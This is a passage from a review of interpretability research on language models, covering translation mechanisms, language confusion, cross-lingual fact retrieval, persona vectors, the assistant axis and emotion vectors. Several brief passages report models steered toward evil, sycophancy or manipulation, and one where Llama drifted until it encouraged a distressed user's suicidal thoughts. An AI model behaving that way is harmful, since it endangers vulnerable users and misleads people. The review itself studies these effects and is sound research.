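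For Xhosa to English, further training on the unpaired text raised Llama's score from 16.84 to 24.81 BLEU, a gain of 7.97. The paired text raised it to 24.88, a gain of 8.04, so Llama achieved 99% of that gain without seeing any translations in this further training. TinyAya gained 3.18 from the unpaired text and 4.34 from the paired text, so the unpaired text produced 73% of the gain from paired text. The results for English to Xhosa are less consistent.

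| Model and direction | Before | After unpaired text | After paired text | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Xhosa to English | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 | 99% |
| TinyAya, Xhosa to English | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 | 73% |
| Llama, English to Xhosa | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 | 38% |
| TinyAya, English to Xhosa | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 | 116% |

The 99% figure therefore applies only to one model learning to translate Xhosa into English. For translation into Xhosa, Llama recovered little more than a third of the gain. TinyAya did slightly better with unpaired text, but all these scores are so low that the translations must have been poor in every version.

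The comparison also favours the unpaired text because only that version included extra English, French and German, which helps prevent a model from losing abilities it already has. Llama's French-to-English score fell from 43.27 to 42.28 after training on the unpaired text, but to 38.87 after training on the paired text. If the paired training damaged the model's English more generally, it would also have lowered the Xhosa-to-English score, making the unpaired text look better. Brinton and colleagues point out the difference in training text and suggest adding similar text to the paired version.

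Even so, this is the most persuasive of their three lines of evidence. A mechanism that had to learn Xhosa–English correspondences from paired sentences should have gained little from unpaired text. But Llama could translate Xhosa to some extent before the experiment, and its original training may have included bilingual text. The extra Xhosa may simply have given an existing mechanism better representations to work with. The result would then show that Llama's translation had been limited by how well it read Xhosa, but not that the later steps are the same as for French or Turkish.

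The model already knew German and Thai much better, so they did not provide a comparable test. Neither kind of text consistently improved translation for these languages, and paired Thai text lowered the English-to-Thai score from 15.21 to 10.31.

### What the heads leave unexplained

Attention heads can bring information about "sleeps" to the position where the French verb is due, but something still has to turn it into "dort". A list of heads therefore doesn't explain why a model writes one French word instead of another. Zhang and colleagues found that neurons do much of this conversion. In their word-translation experiments, patching a layer of neurons after layer 15 typically changed the score of the correct token by more than 5%, and patching the last layer changed it by up to 70%. They used only words that Llama had translated correctly, so their results show which components mattered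 when the model succeeded, but not why it fails on other words.

To translate an idiom such as "kick the bucket" sensibly, a model first has to recognise that it can mean "die". Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, studied how Llama-3.2-1B continues English sentences containing 245 such idioms. The model retrieved the figurative meaning mostly in its first four layers, at the positions of the idiom itself. Removing the attention output of a single early layer at those positions lowered the probability of figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of literal ones by 0.16. The model also kept the literal meaning available through a separate path. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B also processes idioms mostly in its early layers, with some of the same heads active for several idioms.

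Neither study involved translation. But if a translating model processes idioms in the same way, it largely determines an idiom's meaning before the attention heads in its middle layers pass any information on, so those heads could pass on the wrong meaning even if they work correctly.

It is similarly difficult to identify the cause of any single mistranslation. Suppose a model translates "The bank was steep" as "La banque était raide", using the French word for a financial institution instead of "berge", the side of a river. The model may have represented the wrong sense at the position of "bank". It may have represented the right sense there, but the heads failed to carry it to the end of the prompt. Or the heads may have carried it correctly, but later neurons made the more common French word more likely.

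The published experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities. Lasnier and colleagues kept the source sentence the same in both prompts, so their patching can't reveal errors in reading it. Brinton and colleagues swapped whole sentences and summed the effect over every word of the translation, so the choice between "banque" and "berge" would be a small part of the total. Both report averages over many sentences, which one wrong noun would barely change. To explain this error, a researcher would need a matched prompt for this sentence, perhaps one in which an earlier mention of a river makes the model write "berge", and would have to patch at "bank" as well as at the end of the prompt. The known heads would be a reasonable place to start.

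## How a model selects its output language, and why it sometimes fails

A translation prompt names its target language or shows it in examples, but people rarely tell a chat assistant which language to reply in. Someone who asks a question in Turkish expects a Turkish answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) calls this an implicit request, as opposed to an explicit one, such as an English message that asks for a reply in Turkish. *OLA* (2026) treats messages that mix languages as a separate problem, because the model has to infer the right language from context. Once the model has begun its reply, the words it has already written are also a cue.

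### An early cue with a late effect

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) traced how the language of a question determines the language of the answer in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts images and text. They showed the model coloured shapes and asked "What shape is the green marker?" in English, German, French or Chinese. A picture of a circle has no language, so only the question can determine whether the model answers "circle" or "cercle".

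In this model, 32 heads carry information from the relevant part of the image to the position where it produces its answer. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the heads' combined output, the English name of the shape ranked first for every German question and 84% of the French ones. The Chinese name ranked first for the remaining French questions. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run with a different picture and a different language, the model named the other picture's shape in 82% of cases and never changed language.

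Patching a separate group of 16 heads, all in the second half of the network, changed the language of the answer in 95% of cases and never changed the shape. Patching random heads changed neither. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) also found single heads in late layers of Gemma-2-9B that contribute strongly to features for a particular language.

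The 16 heads depend on later neurons to produce the word. When the researchers patched the heads but held the neurons in the last three layers at their original values, the language changed in fewer than 1% of cases. In German, French and Chinese runs, they also added the vector for a new English noun to the residual stream at layer 26 of 36. The model gave that noun in the question's language about 75% of the time. When they added the vector after the language heads had acted, the model usually gave the English word instead.

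The choice of language takes effect late, but information about the language reaches the end of the prompt early. When the researchers set the 16 heads to zero, almost all German answers and 88% of French ones switched to English, but no Chinese answers did. By layer 8, the residual stream at the last position of the Chinese prompts already held enough information to keep the answer Chinese. Replacing the residual stream there with its English average had no effect by itself, but combining this with zeroing the heads turned 89% of the answers into English. Chinese therefore has two routes to the output, and either is enough. The heads can still override the other route, since setting them to their English average instead of zero made every answer English.

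These answers were only a word or so long. The smallest model in the family, with 2 billion parameters, did not separate content from language: patching its supposed language heads copied the other run's word in 56% of cases. In the 8-billion model, a steering vector made from the language heads' outputs also worked on prompts without images. It switched English answers to Chinese every time, and to French or German in about 60 to 65% of cases.

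### Neurons and heads tied to one language

Earlier work looked for components that matter for one language and not for others. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) identified about 1% of a model's neurons as language-specific and switched off those belonging to one language at a time, with randomly chosen neurons as a control. Performance fell mainly in the matching language, though switching off Chinese neurons also affected Japanese and vice versa. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) found many neurons that serve several languages but not all. Switching these off along with a language's own neurons did more damage than switching off its own neurons alone.

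If a model answers coherently in the wrong language after some of its neurons are removed, that is evidence that those neurons helped select the output language. Poor performance in Chinese doesn't show that the removed neurons selected Chinese, because the model may simply have become worse at reading or writing it. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that after removing 1,000 neurons that move internal representations towards the output language, a model sometimes answered a Japanese question in Chinese, or an Italian one in English. Removing 1,000 neurons of another type made Llama-3-8B write gibberish, which is much weaker evidence of what those neurons do.

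*Language Arithmetics* (2025) suppressed language neurons step by step to see which language a model falls back on. Setting the neurons to zero did not trigger a fallback in Llama-3.1-8B, so the experiment set them to −1. Mistral-Nemo required −2.5. A negative value adds the reverse of a neuron's usual contribution, so this method is closer to steering than to ablation. It is therefore weaker evidence than ablation would be that the model normally depends on these neurons to write the language.

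For attention heads, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, measured the damage as perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 9 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. In Aya-23-8B, removing the 2% of heads that mattered most for Chinese raised the perplexity of Chinese text from 8.7 to 14.1. Removing as many random heads raised it only to 8.9. Almost every language suffered most from the loss of its own heads.

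Most of these heads are in the lower layers, whereas Gandikota and colleagues found theirs in the upper half. These heads were identified using perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which depends on everything the model does with a language, including reading it. Gandikota and colleagues selected heads only for their effect on the language of the answer. Some of the heads found through perplexity still seem to influence the output language, since suppressing the English ones made models less likely to summarise foreign articles in English.

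Without suitable controls, a search like this can wrongly identify heads as specialised. Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, switched off 384 heads of Aya-23-8B one at a time and reported that some affected only English or only Hindi. The test used 500 questions per language, and with so many heads, some would look specialised by chance.

### Replies in an unrequested language

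When a model answers in a language the user didn't ask for, either throughout or partway through, researchers call it language confusion. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) prompted the version of Llama-3-8B trained to follow instructions in 15 languages, expecting each reply to be in the language of its prompt. On average, 36.5% of the replies were in the right language from beginning to end. The figure was 99.5% for English, 73% for Spanish and 8% for Hindi. Most of the unwanted text was English.

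These error rates depend heavily on training. Llama-3.1-8B, whose developers trained it for more languages, made almost no such errors on the same test. Models have more trouble when explicitly asked to answer in a different language from the prompt. In 2024, *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* found that even the strongest models it tested did not consistently follow such requests. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) still treats language confusion as a basic obstacle to evaluating models across languages.

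Nie and colleagues found the first token in the wrong language and replaced it with the token that a multilingual version of the model produced for the same prompt. This raised the share of fully correct replies from 36.5% to 68.9%. The text already written is evidently a strong cue for which language to use, and a single English word can lead the model to write the rest of its reply in English.

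They then used the tuned lens at the position just before the switch. In the middle layers, English tokens dominated whether or not the model went on to write in the right language. In the last few layers, the requested language overtook English in the successful replies but not in the failed ones. Nie and colleagues conclude that the failure happens in these layers. But a lens applied near the output mostly shows the token that the model is about to write, so English is expected there when a reply fails. The lens also can't exclude an earlier cause, such as a language signal at layer 8 that was too weak for late components to pick up.

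Nie and colleagues found stronger evidence by setting 100 neurons to zero. They chose the neurons whose importance at the switch points dropped most after multilingual training. The table shows the percentage of lines in the right language.

| Prompt language | Original model | One token replaced | 100 neurons removed | Multilingual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 74.5 | 95.4 | 97.1 | 99.8 |
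| Chinese | 23.4 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| Hindi | 15.1 | 47.6 | 82.7 | 97.5 |
| Korean | 23.6 | 48.6 | 40.3 | 100.0 |
| Average of 14 languages | 35.7 | 71.4 | 77.8 | 97.9 |

Removing the 100 neurons that most often ranked as important at the switch points left the average unchanged, so the improvement didn't come from removing just any late neurons. Accuracy on two other language tasks fell by 1.5 points or less. However, the edit came within five points of multilingual training in only three of the 14 languages, so the paper's claim that it matches such training for most languages is too strong. The method also needs a multilingual version of the model for comparison, and anyone who has one could use it instead.

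Other remedies do not require knowing the cause. *TLPO* (2026) lists further training, examples in the prompt, and a filter that suppresses tokens from the wrong language as the model writes. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) describes another remedy, which needs no further training.

### Telling three failures apart

A model may answer a question correctly in English but not in Marathi for at least three reasons. It may find the answer but write it in the wrong language. It may fail to retrieve the fact when the question is in Marathi. Or it may retrieve the fact and try to write Marathi, but produce the wrong word. An automatic scorer that checks for the right Marathi word marks all three as wrong. The experiments so far suggest how to tell them apart.

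| Failure | Final answer | Readout of the middle layers | Intervention that should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | Right content, wrong language | Right answer in some language | Patch the language heads from a run in the requested language |
| Fact not retrieved | Wrong content | No right answer in any language | Patch in the missing concept from an English run |
| Fact not expressed | Wrong or malformed word in the requested language | Right answer in another language | Change the late layers; supplying the concept should not help |

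Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, used readouts of this kind to find out how many errors arise in the last step. They had Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, and applied the logit lens to each layer. They counted the model as having found the meaning if any layer before the last gave a correct translation in any language other than the source. The proportion of errors that they attribute to the last step is

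Σ(m − f) / Σ(1 − f), summed over all the words,

where m is 1 if the model found the meaning and 0 otherwise, and f is 1 if the final answer was right and 0 otherwise. If the model found the meaning of 70 words out of 100 but translated only 40 correctly, the last step would account for 30 of the 60 errors, or half.

The last step caused more than half of the errors for 65% of language pairs in Aya and 78% in Llama. It caused 91% of Llama's errors from Spanish to Marathi. But Aya found the meaning of only about a quarter of Telugu words, so most of its errors on them came before the last step. Bafna and colleagues also tested four language pairs on Llama-3.1-70B. The larger model found the meaning about as often as the smaller one but expressed it more often, though the last step still caused much of the error.

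This measure probably overstates the problem. It counts the model as having found the meaning if the right word appears in any of several layers and in any of dozens of languages, but it checks only one final answer. It also combines two rows of the table, because it counts a correct word in the wrong language as a failure of the last step. Checking the language of the final answer would separate them. Bayazit and colleagues also showed that the language that appears in the middle layers depends partly on the lens.

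Bafna and colleagues did not intervene on the models, so they did not test whether the words they read from the middle layers affected the answer. A researcher could test this by adapting Gandikota and colleagues' experiment with inserted nouns, inserting the right concept before the late layers and checking whether the model writes the right Marathi word. If it does, the model probably hadn't retrieved the concept in a usable form; if it doesn't, the problem is in expressing it.

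### Facts a model can reach only in English

When models answer factual questions inconsistently across languages, the evidence points to problems in both retrieving the answer and expressing it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, describes research that attributed the inconsistency to the late layers, where the model moves into language-specific representations. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead found a failure in retrieving the answer.

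Researchers studied questions that take two steps, such as "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Anna Faris?" Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "Washington" when asked in English but "Toronto" when asked in Italian. Using attribution patching, they found a group of neurons that represent the United States in several languages. An attention head that attended to information from this group in English attended to information about Canada in Italian. When they strongly amplified the United States neurons in the Italian run, the model answered "Washington".

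This shows that the model can complete the second step in Italian when the intervention supplies the right country, but not why the model failed to find that country on its own. Misrouting to Canada can't be the whole explanation, since the capital of Canada is Ottawa.

Tests on more questions support the idea of a shared mechanism. Seven of the ten most important heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. Removing the top 40 heads reduced accuracy from 87% to almost zero on the questions used for this test, while removing random heads had little effect. On the full test set, though, the model answered only 23% of questions correctly in English, 20% in Italian and 10% in Japanese, so most of its errors were not specific to a language.

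Sun and colleagues then trained only those 40 heads on 2,000 Japanese examples. Accuracy in Japanese doubled to 20%, and rose by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points in the six other non-English languages. English gained 4.4 points, so the gap with English narrowed for Japanese but widened for the others. Training the 100 lowest-ranked heads instead produced about two-thirds of the average gain. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from practice with two-step questions rather than from repairing particular heads.

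In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) controlled more carefully for missing knowledge. They tested Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, and kept only questions whose steps the model could answer separately in the language being tested. Llama still got about two-thirds of the combined questions wrong in every language, including English. For each of the other languages, it answered only about 400 to 600 questions correctly in English but incorrectly in that language.

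For these questions, Kim and colleagues doubled the output of a set of heads that help connect the two steps in all five languages. This corrected 37% to 52% of Llama's errors, depending on the language, and 12% to 35% of Qwen's. Doubling the output of random heads in the same layers corrected about 10% of Llama's errors and 5% of Qwen's. In many cases, therefore, the model had failed to combine facts that it could retrieve one at a time. Doubling the connecting heads' output changed the models' scores on an English knowledge test by at most 2.1 points.

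Kim and colleagues also looked for heads that connect the steps in only one language, and found almost no overlap between languages. They had already excluded the heads that ranked highly in all five languages, so the remaining sets were bound to overlap less. Their result therefore does not necessarily contradict Sun and colleagues' study, which found that seven out of ten heads were shared.

Kim and colleagues found that the shared heads' outputs were almost exactly as large in failed runs as in successful ones. These measurements don't support their suggestion that the heads contribute too weakly when the model fails. The outputs may instead contain the wrong information, or contain it in a form that later layers don't use. To find out, researchers would have to compare the directions of the outputs, which Kim and colleagues leave for future work.

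## How a text predictor comes to speak as an assistant

The base models in Lasnier and colleagues' experiments could translate without being trained as assistants, because after five example translations in the prompt, a sixth was the likely continuation. Similarly, when a prompt breaks off mid-conversation, a base model continues with something the next speaker might plausibly say.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a model has to represent what each character knows and wants. Developers can get a rudimentary assistant from a base model by naming one of the speakers "Assistant". In 2021, Askell and colleagues did this by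 placing fourteen example conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request.

Post-training adjusts the weights so that the assistant's turns are closer to what the developers want. Marks and colleagues propose that this mostly selects and refines one character from the many that the base model can already write. That would explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". They also cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to answer as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although its training had included no examples of this. *Story Imprinting* (2026) similarly reports that models given further training on stories about human characters showed some of those characters' traits when replying as the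 assistant.

Ordinary text about a character can therefore change an assistant's replies. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their proposal explains. Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether post-training reuses the base model's representations, so they have compared the internals of models before and after post-training.

### Comparing base and assistant versions

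Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, patched activations between true statements and matching false ones, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They mapped the layers and positions at which patching made each model classify the false statement as true. The maps for the base and assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements, two of which concerned translations between Spanish and English. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the researchers first set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, so the maps agree wherever patching had little effect. Still, the few influential positions were nearly the same in both versions.

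The researchers then patched activations from one version into the other. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the assistant, but those from the assistant often failed in the base model. Post-training had apparently kept the old representations usable while adding new ones. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was similar in both versions, but the direction associated with refusing harmful requests differed.

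A crosscoder can look for such additions feature by feature. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs the activations of two models from one shared list of features:

h_base ≈ Σ f(j) · d_base(j)

h_chat ≈ Σ f(j) · d_chat(j), summed over all features j, plus a constant vector for each model.

Here f(j) is the activity of feature j, and d_base(j) and d_chat(j) are the vectors it contributes in the base model and the chat model. If d_base(j) is close to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

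Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this appearance is often false. The original training method gives each feature a penalty equal to its activity multiplied by the combined length of its two vectors. Suppose both models represent recipes with a vector of length 1 and the feature's activity is 3. One shared feature has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Two separate features, one for each model, have a total penalty of 3 + 3 = 6, so training does not favor the shared feature, and the crosscoder may list recipes as new to the chat model. The penalty can also shrink a weak base vector to zero even though the base model uses the concept.

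In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, most of the 3,176 features that appeared unique to the chat version had one of these problems. A different training method, which keeps only the most active features and doesn't penalize length, largely avoided them. The genuinely new features responded to turn markers, personal questions, false information and various reasons for refusing, which an assistant needs to recognize but a predictor of web pages mostly doesn't.

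This study covered one layer of a small model, but its results fit the earlier research that *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) summarises, in which further training mainly adjusted existing circuits. Marks and colleagues warn that such evidence may be biased, because researchers will overestimate reuse if the representations a model reuses are easier to interpret than those it learns in post-training.

### Computing a persona vector

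In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in activation space that correspond to character traits. Marks and colleagues report that the traits included evil, sycophancy and a propensity to hallucinate, and that adding a vector to the activations produced the matching behaviour. The vector for evil could be broken down into more specific features, such as insults and psychological manipulation.

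Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used this method on Llama-3.2-3B for 16 traits. For empathy, the procedure was:

1. Write five pairs of instructions, with one in each pair asking for compassionate replies and the other for detached ones.
2. Combine all ten instructions with 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job, and record the model's activations as it writes the 400 replies.
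3. Have another model score each reply for empathy from 0 to 100. Keep the compassionate replies that score above 50 and the detached ones that score below 50.
4. Average the activations over the tokens of each reply and then over the replies in each group, and subtract:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it).

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (5, 2) with empathy and (2, 2) without. Then v is (3, 0). The second number might represent the subject of job loss, which cancels out because both groups discuss the same situations.

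To monitor a trait, researchers measure how far a new activation extends in the direction of v. An activation of (4, 7) has a score of 4, whatever the 7 represents. Karny and colleagues calculated such scores at the end of a chatbot's instructions, so that users could see its likely personality before talking to it. Users' own guesses differed from the vector scores on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. This doesn't prove that the users were wrong about how the chatbot would behave, because the study didn't compare their guesses with its behaviour.

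The same vector can be used to steer the model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) sets the vector's strength as a fraction of the residual stream's typical length at that layer, so at a strength of 0.5 the added vector is half as long as a typical activation. Subtracting the vector suppresses the trait, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests doing this when further training has introduced an unwanted trait.

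Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in the training that produced the base version of OLMo-3-7B. Since a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, they described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of this training, and even very early ones could steer the finished assistant. This is good evidence that post-training reuses existing directions for these traits. The vectors' effects on evil and sycophancy weakened mainly when the developers trained the model on preferences between replies, which suggests that post-training changes how readily a trait appears more than how the model represents it.

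Steering can also make text incoherent, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues had to choose steering strengths that avoided this. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that vectors for two traits can interfere with each other, and that the standard procedure fails to extract some traits.

### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended the method from single traits to whole characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including consultants, bards and ghosts, and generated 1,200 replies for each role. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average over the roles from the average over the model's ordinary replies:

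axis = mean(ordinary replies) − mean(role vectors).

Roles such as reviewer and analyst are near the assistant end of this axis, and bards and ghosts are towards the other. The researchers also found the direction along which the roles differed most, without using information about which replies were ordinary. In the middle layer of each model, this direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the axis. Resemblance to the assistant is therefore a major way the models distinguish characters.

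Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to stop identifying as AIs. When instructed to act as an economist, Qwen normally wrote that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

Lu and colleagues also took the axis from assistant versions of Gemma and Llama and used it to steer the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious purpose. The axis therefore seems to have first represented helpful humans and only later become associated with AI.

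### Drift over long conversations

A model can also move along the axis without steering. Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of AI self-awareness. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So a reply's position seems to depend more on the current request than on gradual movement, although that request usually follows from the earlier conversation.

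To limit drift, the researchers set a minimum position τ on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the axis scaled to length 1 and ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v and raises the position to 5. An activation already at 7 stays the same. In a simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts, and this limit mitigated the harm. With the best settings, scores for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed. The researchers had selected the settings partly for those scores, however, so other tasks might suffer more.

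When developers assign a model a different character, it tends to drift back towards its ordinary behaviour. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight fictional personas, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and held conversations of just over 100 rounds. Some conversations consisted of interview questions about the character, and others of ordinary requests, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The researchers inserted the same set of test questions at ten points in each conversation.

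The models gradually lost their characters' knowledge and style, especially in conversations made up of ordinary requests. Their scores on a personality questionnaire moved from those of the assigned character towards those of the same model without a persona. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished the two had fallen by 41%. The conversations fitted easily within the length that each model could process, so the models still had access to the description of the character. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted significantly.

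Lu and colleagues' results offer a partial explanation for the decline, since bounded practical requests kept their models near the assistant end of the axis. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked the same test questions after short and long conversations, so the latest message alone can't explain it. They suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the effect of the persona's description. They measured only the replies' text, but testing this idea would require tracking how much information from the description still reaches the current position.

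### Emotion concepts in Claude

An assistant's tone also varies within a conversation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model much larger than those in the persona studies. They had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each emotion and averaged the activations, starting at the 50th token of each story. They then subtracted the mean over all the emotions from each emotion's average. Finally, they removed the main directions in which activations varied on neutral text, since these could affect the scores for reasons unrelated to emotion.

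The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, changing only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain changed their activity. To test whether the vectors influenced Claude's stated preferences, the researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and gave each activity an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. They then added a vector at the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, Claude would now choose an activity over one that had been rated equally about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% of the time with the "hostile" vector.

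The added vectors were half as long as a typical activation, so these figures may overstate the emotion directions' normal influence. The researchers found no lasting activity that represented the assistant's emotional state. Activity along the emotion directions reflected whichever emotion was relevant to the text at that point, including other people's emotions. Attention heads could still retrieve earlier emotional information when it was needed.

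Sofroniew and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "functional emotions" and stress that it doesn't imply Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that human emotions have variable neural signatures and reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's vectors only adjust its output. This is a reason to doubt the comparison with human emotion, but not the measured effects on Claude's choices.

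### Do trait directions work in other languages?

Researchers usually compute trait vectors from English text. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) used translated roles and questions to compute a separate assistant axis for Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages. Subtraction should remove whatever is common to all text in a language such as Swahili, provided that the model writes in that language both as itself and in its roles.

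The cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.743. It ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, and tended to be higher for languages with more text on the web. Chinese was an exception, at 0.621. Two separate runs in English had a similarity of 0.969, and two in Swahili 0.886. If the true English and Swahili directions were identical, random variation of that size would lower their similarity only to about 0.93, so it can't explain the observed 0.378.

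Other differences between the languages might explain this. The model fully adopted its roles in 82% of replies in the languages with the most text but only 38% in those with the least. Nobody checked the translations by hand, and the automatic judge may have been less reliable in some languages. Vectors computed by a method closer to Chen and colleagues' were more alike across languages. Their average similarity to the English vector was 0.918 for the languages with the most web text and 0.713 for those with the least.

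An English vector may still work in another language when the similarity is low. The earliest vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted had a similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but could still steer the model. When Yoo and colleagues steered Qwen strongly towards the assistant end in nine languages, the English axis and each language's own axis reduced harmful replies by similar amounts. They also cite Kim and Kang, who found that vectors for evil transfer better from languages with a lot of text to languages with little than the other way round.

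*Personality Vector* (2025) tested transfer by changing weights instead of activations. The weight changes came from training on English dialogue, and adding them to Korean and Chinese models shifted their personalities as intended. Traits therefore seem to transfer better than the angles between vectors suggest, but the few direct tests cover only a handful of traits.

Thresholds may transfer less well to other languages. Lu and colleagues' limit on drift uses a minimum position that they calculated from English replies. Qwen's ordinary replies fell below this minimum in all 30 other languages, so the limit would alter replies that hadn't drifted.

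### Why controlling a trait does not explain a reply

Suppose adding an empathy vector changes a reply about eggs from "Bring a pan of water to the boil" to "Happy to help! Bring a pan of water to the boil". The vector caused the opening phrase, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote "pan" or how it will choose the cooking time. Researchers computed the vector by averaging over all the tokens in hundreds of replies, which removed the information that distinguishes one sentence from another.

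Lu and colleagues examined nearly 19,000 ordinary chat replies and found that all the directions separating the roles they studied together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. They think the rest is largely content and syntax. A position on one axis also doesn't fully describe a character. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant on that axis, but the models gave more harmful replies after playing a demon.

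Steering also doesn't identify the usual cause of a trait. If an unsteered reply begins with "Happy to help!", the greeting may come from the empathy direction, from a phrase the model learned in post-training, or from a similar greeting earlier in the chat. To find out, a researcher could remove the activation's component along the empathy direction during that reply and see whether the greeting disappears. If it did, the researcher could then trace which heads and neurons had produced that component. Explaining "pan" would need a separate trace, because the same greeting could have led to instructions for baking bread.

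## What a model tracks about the user and earlier turns

Suppose a user writes "Ann has the key and Joe has the map" early in a chat, and several messages later asks "Who has the map?" Both messages are in the model's prompt, and attention heads have to bring the name "Joe" from the earlier message to the position where the reply begins.

The first message contains two names, so besides copying a name, the model has to record which person goes with which object. Researchers call this binding. Because heads can't use later text, the position of "map" can take in information about "Joe", which comes earlier, but not the other way round. Earlier studies found that models collect information about a whole pair at its last word. When the question arrives, later heads can use this information to find the right pair and retrieve the name.

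### Three signals for finding the right pair

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine three signals to do this:

- The positional signal gives the pair's place in the list. The map is in the second pair, so the answer is the person in the second pair.
- The lexical signal gives the word in the question, "map", and the answer is whatever shares a pair with it.
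- The reflexive signal points straight to the answer, "Joe".

The model needs the reflexive signal, though it looks redundant, when the answer comes before the word in the question. If the question mentions "map" and the answer is "Joe", the model can't store "map" at the position of "Joe" for a later search to find, so it must first work out a pointer to "Joe". The lexical signal is enough for the question "What does Joe have?", because the answer comes after "Joe".

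In ordinary text all three signals lead to the same answer, so the researchers used patching to separate them. In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position of the second prompt into the first prompt, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer. Each signal would then lead to a different answer.

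| Signal | What the patch carries over | Predicted reply to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |

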